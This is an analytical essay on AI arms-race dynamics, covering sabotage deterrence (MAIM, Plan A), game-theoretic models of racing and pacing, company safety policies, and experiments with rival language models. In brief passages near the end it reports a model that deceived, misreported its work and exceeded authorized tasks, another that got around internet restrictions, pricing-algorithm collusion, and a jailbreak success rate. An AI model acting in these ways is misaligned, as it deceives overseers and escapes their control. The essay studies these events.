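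Supporters also fear what an authoritarian winner would do. Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and Anthropic warns that AI could remove this limit. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In one US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results concern misuse and don't show how the models would treat another country's systems. Katzke and Futerman answer that an American monopoly could end democracy too, since whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country.

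A person could accept that answer and still prefer an American monopoly to a Chinese one. But this preference is about who wins, and it can make conflict more likely because it is a form of enmity, which makes the leader in the race model less careful.

### When several states already have systems in use

An American lead at the frontier still leaves other countries' systems in use. Anthropic says that China's military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. According to Fortune figures cited by Kumari, Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads last year on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anyone can download and run these models, and whoever leads cannot recall the copies.

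A weaker system can still start a damaging fight. In the river dispute, a system trained to refuse anything below an equal share would refuse a smaller one even from a much stronger opponent. Falling behind may also lead a government to give its systems more dangerous jobs. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

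It may not even be clear who is ahead. Anthropic says that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security forces. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore each believe that their deployed systems would win, which is the private information problem that a lead was supposed to reduce.

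The case for keeping a lead is compatible with narrow agreements on systems already in use, and may need them. Bessent said that competition did not affect the understanding between Trump and Xi that a human must be involved in any major military operation. The leading country can also share some safety methods without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues give the example of the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The leading country could similarly publish tests for AI systems that negotiate or control weapons, while keeping its methods for building more capable models secret.

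## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival might attack a country that was about to win the race to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the fear of such an attack could deter countries from trying to win. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They think states would behave this way anyway and propose ways to make the behavior more predictable, but they deny that they are calling for attacks.

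### How the threat would work

The bid that worries them most is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. A country that started one might turn a lead of a few months into an advantage nobody could overcome. It could also lose control of the result, which would endanger even its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. This is Fearon's commitment problem, except that the side falling behind can also choose sabotage, an option between war and surrender.

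A rival would first have to notice the bid, through spies or by watching data centers from outside. It would then respond in steps, known as an escalation ladder, with each step giving the other side a chance to stop. It might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

The threat of sabotage makes the bid less attractive because the bid will probably fail. Suppose a country holds 50 of the 100 units at stake and would get all 100 by completing its project. If sabotage stops the project, the country ends up with 40, because it has wasted 10. If the chance of being stopped is *q*, the bid is worth 100(1 − *q*) + 40*q* = 100 − 60*q* on average, so the country holds back only if *q* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If rivals who stopped the project would also attack other targets and leave the country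 with nothing, a *q* above 50% is enough.

Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND object that a country loses about as much by halting its program as by having it sabotaged. If so, a sabotaged country in the example would keep the same 50 units as one that held back, and any chance of success would make the bid worth trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a country that races anyway, because the country has to spend money protecting its project, and if it ignores mild warnings, its rivals learn that it is set on dominance. The threat might also steer it toward less dangerous methods than a recursion.

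They recommend that states keep the arrangement stable by discussing in advance what would provoke sabotage, opening their projects to inspection, and not fortifying data centers in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. In Fearon's model, a rising power can avoid war by visibly limiting its own strength, and leaving data centers exposed would have a similar effect.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

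Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Their points bear on four conditions that MAIM needs:

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the forbidden act | Radar detects a missile launch | Large data centers are visible, but the work inside them is not |
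| They agree roughly where the line lies | A launch is unmistakable | AI takes over research gradually |
| They can carry out the threat | Enough weapons survive a first strike to destroy the attacker | A damaged project may recover or move elsewhere |
| They can stop short of war | Both sides know that an attack would bring ruin | Each act of sabotage could bring retaliation |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before completion, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. A saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike and doesn't need to reveal itself. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage can stop a project, but it makes a poor warning. If the first steps on the escalation ladder are meant to warn a country that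 it has crossed a line, the country has to know who is objecting and to what. A country that doesn't know who sabotaged it might also blame the wrong rival.

### Seeing a bid in time

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at, for example, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is too late, since AIs improving AI might by then move too fast for anyone to respond. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Amodei says AI is already helping to build its successors, so governments would have to decide how much help counts as crossing the line.

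Progress in software is especially hard to see. A model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too, so a rival learns little from knowing what its developer was aiming for. Developers can also make a finished model more capable through further training or better tools, and even they can't fully predict the gains. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the plan for getting them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state doesn't know when to carry out the threat.

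Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not specified how destructive, yet no one has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. However, the gradual automation of a laboratory would be harder to notice than a sudden blackout.

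A government might also strike on a false alarm. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival secretly starts a recursion. Spies detect 90% of real recursions, but they also report one in 10% of the years when there is none. Over 1,000 years, 50 contain a recursion and the spies detect 45 of them, while the other 950 years produce 95 false alarms. About two in three alarms are therefore false. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the forbidden act is rare and the evidence is ambiguous.

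Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that without an agreed escalation ladder, a frightened government might go straight to war. This is a good argument for a ladder if a recursion takes a year, because a government can start with a mild response and wait for better evidence. If a recursion takes two weeks, the government may have to skip the mild responses, and a false alarm becomes much more dangerous.

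### Whether sabotage would work without starting a war

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI projects are currently easy to sabotage because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, their security is lax, and their supply chains are fragile. MIRI doubts that these weaknesses are enough, because developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and spread their work over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI cites, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides down but stopped neither. The exercises are weak evidence of how governments would act, but the results fit MIRI's view that sabotage delays projects.

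Delaying a destabilizing project may be enough for MAIM to work, since Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold it off for some years while states arrange something more reliable. But if the prospect of delay doesn't deter a country that expects either to rule the world or be ruled, its rivals would have to threaten targets beyond AI, which MIRI considers much more likely to lead to escalation.

Retaliation could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might accept some risk of American dominance to avoid risking nuclear war. Most people also regard training AI as a normal business activity and would see bombing a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes, and they argue that a bid for total dominance could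 itself count as an act of war. Such a change would make the threat of sabotage more credible but also give governments an excuse to attack projects with ordinary aims.

How much risk a government would accept depends on what it thinks superintelligence could do to it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could never test its plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or disconnect them from networks. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still protect itself and has much less reason to sabotage the leader.

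Mueller explains in the same collection why this may not prevent an attack: leaders who falsely believe a rival is about to neutralize their nuclear weapons could still strike. He describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects, which are protecting the projects, threatening retaliation, and reassuring rivals through openness or shared technology. MAIM relies on openness but discourages heavy protection, because it depends on projects staying vulnerable. Kreps and colleagues also disagree about speed. Kreps thinks a fast, transparent race might be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, while Brundage thinks fast competition leads developers to cut corners.

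### Threats that back an agreement

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could monitor these more easily, though the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combined control of chips with a threat to destroy them. The scenario depicts a deal the group recommends, Plan A, in which the United States and China ban recursions, publish their AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a recursion.

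The threat is there in case the deal collapses, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033. The deal would therefore let each country destroy the other's new data centers, which he calls mutually assured compute destruction. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without bombing American or Chinese soil.

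Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how dangerous the extra computing power could become. As the research group reads the plan, the world's supply grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and every 10-fold increase makes a recursion about 5 times faster. A recursion that would take a year at the start would take about 15 days (365/25) in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other side would have to detect the cheating, decide what to do and destroy the data centers within that time.

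Under Plan A, a country might also decide not to punish a cheater, because it would lose its own data centers in return, and with them much of its economy. Countries refrain from nuclear attacks for a similar reason, since they would lose their own cities in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Forethought calculates that by 2040, destroying the new data centers would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth.

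Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be high. If it were low, a government might threaten destruction over a tariff. He wants governments to use destruction only against something they fear even more, and he accepts that they might let a moderately risky project go ahead. He thinks the world would still be safer than on its current course, because it would have had several extra years to prepare. Forethought would rather restrict new hardware and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but points out that an algorithm, unlike a data center, can't be destroyed once someone has invented it.

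*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from the same month, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. In the scenario, the two presidents "bargain and threaten" over a risky new training method until they agree to ban it. The critique asks whether the world would regularly face crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. It also notes that radar gives clear evidence of a missile launch, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project would be the opinion of experts who often disagree. A country less dependent on AI chips might trigger the destruction just to weaken its rival. One of the plan's authors answered that the group would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation.

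Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centers could tempt a country to strike first. A country with nuclear submarines can wait out a false alarm because the submarines would survive an attack. But a country that expects to lose its data centers within hours has a reason to use them, or to attack its rival's, before that happens.

### What deterrence does to the risk of AI conflict

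If the threat works, no country gets close enough to dominance to frighten another into a preventive attack, and developers have less reason to hurry, which could reduce the pressure to neglect safety. But deterrence would leave several countries with AI systems of similar strength, which would still have to bargain with one another. A threat to sabotage the next generation of AI would not help reconcile the two fairness rules in the river dispute.

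The sabotage could itself become a conflict among AI systems, because governments would probably use deployed systems to look for weaknesses in rival projects and to defend their own. Suppose two countries each lose a fifth of their progress to the other's attacks, as might happen in a real version of MIRI's exercises. Both would gain from a truce, but each would have to trust the other to stop its secret attacks.

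Private information makes such a truce harder to reach. A country can't prove that it has secret access to a rival's data center without helping the rival block that access, so each side may underestimate the other's ability to sabotage it.

The inspections that accompany deterrence might let governments notice dangerous bargaining behavior in each other's AI systems before those systems are used. Governments could also insist on testing their systems together. Wildeford and Delaney consider hiding and fortifying projects a risky but possible alternative to accepting MAIM, but a country that did this would give up these opportunities.

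The faster the response must be, the less control humans have over it. To make the threat in Plan A credible, Forethought suggests that governments might eventually program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers when the systems detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. A cheater could then no longer hope that a president would hesitate, but officials would lose their chance to catch a false alarm.

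## Does competition reduce safety, and does shared danger restrain it?

A developer that expects a disaster to ruin it along with its rivals has a reason to slow down even if nobody asks. If that reason were enough to make developers careful, treaties, leads over competitors and threats of sabotage would be less necessary. Supporters of a joint slowdown think it is too weak, because each developer gains too much by being first. In 2026, economists and philosophers published several models of this trade-off. In some, a large enough danger stops the race, while in one the size of the danger makes no difference.

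### A race that could settle either way

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1. The level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a fixed speed *g*, below the maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below this safety threshold. If that firm exceeds it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

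A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 10% a year at full speed, β is 6%, and *g* is 0.5. If two evenly matched firms both race, their profits grow by α − β, or 4% a year. If both pace themselves along the safety threshold, they develop at half speed and their profits grow by 2% a year. Pacing removes the danger and lowers each firm's profit growth by 2 percentage points.

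Let *r* be the rate at which the firms discount future profits, and let λ be the yearly hazard, or risk of disaster, above the threshold. In the simplest case λ is constant and works like extra discounting. For firms that start level at the threshold with current profits of 1, all future profits are worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, and

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), which here is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2% a year. With a discount rate of 8% and a hazard of 3%, pacing is worth 1/0.06, or about 16.7 times current yearly profits, while racing is worth 1/0.07, or about 14.3 times.

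Both firms would then prefer to pace together, but they may race anyway. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 5 points of growth. When both slow down, each gets 3 of those points back because its rival is no longer pulling ahead. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard above 5%, and only the leading firm can avoid any hazard this way, since the danger depends on the more capable system. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three regions:

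| Yearly hazard in the example | Which pattern can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Only racing |
| 2% to 5% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Only pacing |

In the middle region, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one numerical example, a firm with a small lead slows down, its rival catches up, and the race resumes. The firm that had the lead earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so it has no reason to slow down. An agreement could help here, without changing any firm's profits, by giving each firm reason to expect restraint from the other.

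Safety research also makes restraint easier. If *g* rises to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall to 1% and 2.5%, because firms can stay safe while developing faster. But firms already above the threshold have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and their existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime. With a 3% hazard and the other figures above, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about 3.4 years, but would rather race than wait longer. Lifland thinks safety work needs many more years. If he is right, self-interest alone might not sustain the pause he wants.

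### How much danger one developer can remove

In this model, the leader can remove all of the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that a developer who holds back removes none of the danger, and gets a much bleaker result.

In Tan's model, two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first bears a cost and then either wins a prize or causes a catastrophe that hurts both players equally. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 10, the chance of success is 50%, and each player loses 500 in a catastrophe. Deploying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 − 10 = −210. Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.5 × 500 = −250, because the player faces the same risk of catastrophe but cannot win the prize. The player therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss.

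Making the catastrophe ten times worse changes the two figures to −2,460 and −2,500. The difference is still 40, because both figures include the same expected loss from the catastrophe. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 20 to 520, and a worse catastrophe widens it.

A player that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's chance of success is only 40%, letting the rival go first is worth −300, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 40 to 90. In this case, the worse the catastrophe would be, the larger that advantage becomes. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has justified competing by saying that others would be less safe.

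Tan's result assumes that if one player waits, the rival deploys today, so waiting never gives anyone time for more safety research. If the rival would also wait a year, and a year's research would raise the chance of success from 50% to 60%, waiting would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.1 × 500 = 50, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan notes that in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where the players choose before the race begins, a severe enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable. The cancellation is therefore most relevant when a player is making a final decision and the rival is certain to deploy.

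Tan proposes two remedies, a penalty that only the deployer pays and a promise to share the prize. The penalty would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Nobody could post that much collateral against global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still help. In the example, competition would stop causing premature deployment only if the player that held back received about 49% of the prize.

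Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory ends in catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely. Winning safely is worth 1, and the cost of a catastrophe can be any multiple of that. For evenly matched states that get nothing if they lose, and that are fairly sure what building superintelligence would take, the formulas give these results:

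| Cost of a catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 times | Race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Pause if the other state pauses, race if it races |
| Above 8.9 times | Pause whatever the other state does |

If a loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the loser gets nothing and the states are twice as uncertain about what superintelligence requires, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other gambles on overtaking it.

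Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be worse than losing to the most hated rival, so a state can prefer defeat to a risky victory. This matters in practice only if leaders see catastrophe that way. Roussel and colleagues believe they increasingly do, and cite polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what the people who would decide think. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump's promise in September 2026 not to slow AI development suggests that he fears losing more than catastrophe.

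### The prize for speed and the number of rivals

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, takes a position between these extremes. Three labs each build their own system, and each system adds a third of the total danger, so a lab that slows down alone can remove only its own third. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the value of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. Gan follows them from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

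| | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 55 | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs race | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 | 81% |

To explain why the labs race, Gan calculates how much another month of delay must lower cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) for a lab to accept it. Under a common rule, the labs accept the delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. Racing labs require a reduction of about 0.083, of which 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from each lab's disregard for the others' losses, and 0.075 from the prize.

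How much of the risk is due to the prize depends on whether it is removed first or second. Removing it first reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If labs first took full account of the harm they might do to each other, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the prize would then account for only 39% of the total reduction. The two causes reinforce each other, so neither has a single correct share.

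The calculation also assumes a race. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and makes the prize just strong enough for labs to put half their computing power into research. In the resulting model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan has therefore worked out how strong the prize must be if labs race this fast, but has not shown that they will. If the period lasted less than about 13 months at full speed, no prize in the model could explain the assumed behavior.

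Two of the results are useful even if the percentages are wrong. When Gan makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster. Requiring more safety work may therefore achieve less than it appears to unless the requirement also limits speed. When a single lab adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partway, which brings only part of the rule's benefit.

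More rivals make the race more dangerous in Gan's calculations, as they usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Gan reports a similar result from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed. In Gan's calculations, however, each added lab brings its own computing power. If each also brings a fixed amount of new danger, each lab may do less research, but the total danger still rises with every lab added, from one to five. This supports Torges's preference for a joint system, although none of these models includes the danger of concentrating power in one organization.

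### What rivals can see

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore examine what happens when a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race unnoticed during that delay and build a lasting lead before its rival responds.

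When the hazard is higher, firms can keep pacing despite much longer delays in seeing each other's progress. In the example above, firms facing a hazard of 3% a year would keep pacing even if each saw the other's progress about six years late. At 2.1%, just above the lower cutoff, a delay of more than about seven months would make cheating worthwhile. Above 5%, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay. Embedded evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the delay, and would help most when the hazard is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile.

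Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite danger, that teams may take fewer precautions when they know how close their rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also study how incomplete knowledge of rivals' capabilities affects safety, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Roussel and colleagues cite that paper to support the view that evenly matched rivals are the most tempted to cut corners. If so, telling two developers that they are evenly matched could make both less careful.

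The models disagree mainly because of timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other indefinitely, so a firm that sees cheating can punish it, and the prospect of punishment deters both from cheating. Tan expects that monitoring would calm a race while everyone could see that no rival was close to finishing, but that a trailing state that saw its rival about to finish might rush to deploy an unsafe system. Evaluators could reduce this problem by reporting whether a developer was keeping to the agreed pace without revealing exactly how far it had got.

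Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals would read the findings too, so the idea is more useful as an explanation of why secrecy encourages racing than as a plan.

### How people behave in an experimental race

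In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices they had made. For players who always chose unsafe development, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

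Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured separately, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

They then looked for other patterns among 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80–90% higher if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to play unsafe more often. If both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead, but this estimate was barely significant in one version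 of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

The copying fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms race or pace according to what they expect from each other. It gives some hope that other developers could copy one developer's visible restraint. But every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. It also doesn't test whether shared danger restrains them, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A version in which one player's recklessness could ruin both would be much closer to the question about AI.

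### What companies have done

AI companies have made allowances for competition in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards even during development for a model at the "Critical" level. But the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a less careful rival releases a high-risk system. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

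*Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches conditions to the clause. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce any adjustment, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept the recommendations of its internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee.

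Such a clause could discourage carelessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep pacing because each expects the other to race if it cheats, and a company could make the same threat publicly. OpenAI's version would be a weak threat because the company says only that it may respond, and promises to limit its response. It would do little to deter a rival, but would give OpenAI a justification for doing less on safety.

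Anthropic went further and dropped a pledge in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic explained that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

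This is some of the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because a company changed its policy and named its competitors as part of the reason. It doesn't establish that Anthropic then did less safety work, and a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons might also blame its rivals. Still, the change fits Amodei's call seven months later for the whole industry to slow down. A firm in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model would behave this way, refusing to pause alone but welcoming a joint pause. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks shows that it will still make small sacrifices on its own.

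The best recent evidence on the other side is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

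The decision shows that competitive pressure does not always win, but it is a poor test of how a company treats dangers that fall on others. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI's customers and the public wanted the same thing. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its models had attacked Hugging Face. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, a few days before shelving the model, OpenAI had stopped training and some other uses of its most powerful systems because a different model had got around its internet restrictions. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra although outside testers could not say whether it was safe, so a company's response to competition can evidently change within months.

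*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave them a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies added no further protections. With practical protections, the average estimate was 10% or lower. These estimates are opinions, and the survey's definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include a loss of $100 billion. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They write that companies that invest heavily in reducing risks may lose ground to faster ones. They also find limited evidence on whether the safety measures several leading developers have adopted will work in the long run.

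For better evidence, researchers would need to know how long each company tested each model, how many people and how much computing power it assigned to safety, and how close its nearest rival was at the time. Companies mostly keep these figures private. Researchers would also have to separate the effects of competition from those of other changes. More capable models need more testing, and public attention rises after every incident, so safety work could grow during a race and still fall further behind what is necessary. The hazard that determines the choice between racing and pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is also unknown, as is the hazard that executives and presidents believe they face.

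None of these models includes deployed AI systems that bargain with one another, so they do not show whether less safety work leads to conflict among such systems. Researchers could study this directly by giving copies of one AI model different amounts of safety training and counting how often each copy fails to reach a deal in the same set of disputes.

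## Do separately built AI systems clash in tests and in use?

Torges predicts that systems from different developers may fail to reach deals even when each behaves well. By late 2026, researchers had tested dozens of language models against one another in games, negotiations and mock wars, and AI agents had done damage outside the laboratory. Much of this evidence is about problems other than the one Torges describes.

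Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict from miscoordination, in which the agents share a goal, and from collusion, in which they cooperate against people's wishes. Collusion has already appeared in commerce. German gas stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, and investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

To test miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on the American rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. A vision model described traffic scenes to both copies, and each decided what its car would do. The trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers deliberately trained the copies to disagree and gave them no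 chance to agree on a side first, so the result shows how much damage incompatible conventions can do, but not how often developers create them.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict, because a more capable agent may also be better at pursuing its own interests at others' expense.

### Repeated games between rival models

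*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the largest comparison, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 standard games, most of them lasting ten rounds. The models were about equally good at coordination games, including the concert game, with scores between 0.62 and 0.85. But in games where a player can gain by not cooperating, the least cooperative model cooperated 1.5% of the time and the most cooperative 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A model's developer was a better predictor of its willingness to cooperate than its size or reasoning ability.

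Three of the models show how different the habits are:

| | Cooperated overall | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Claude and Gemini both cooperate readily, but neither readily resumes cooperating after the other player defects. Two such models could cooperate for a long time and then stop permanently after one misread move, much as the small agents trained by Stastny and colleagues punished each other over honest disagreements. In the last round, when nobody can retaliate, Gemini always defects and Claude usually doesn't.

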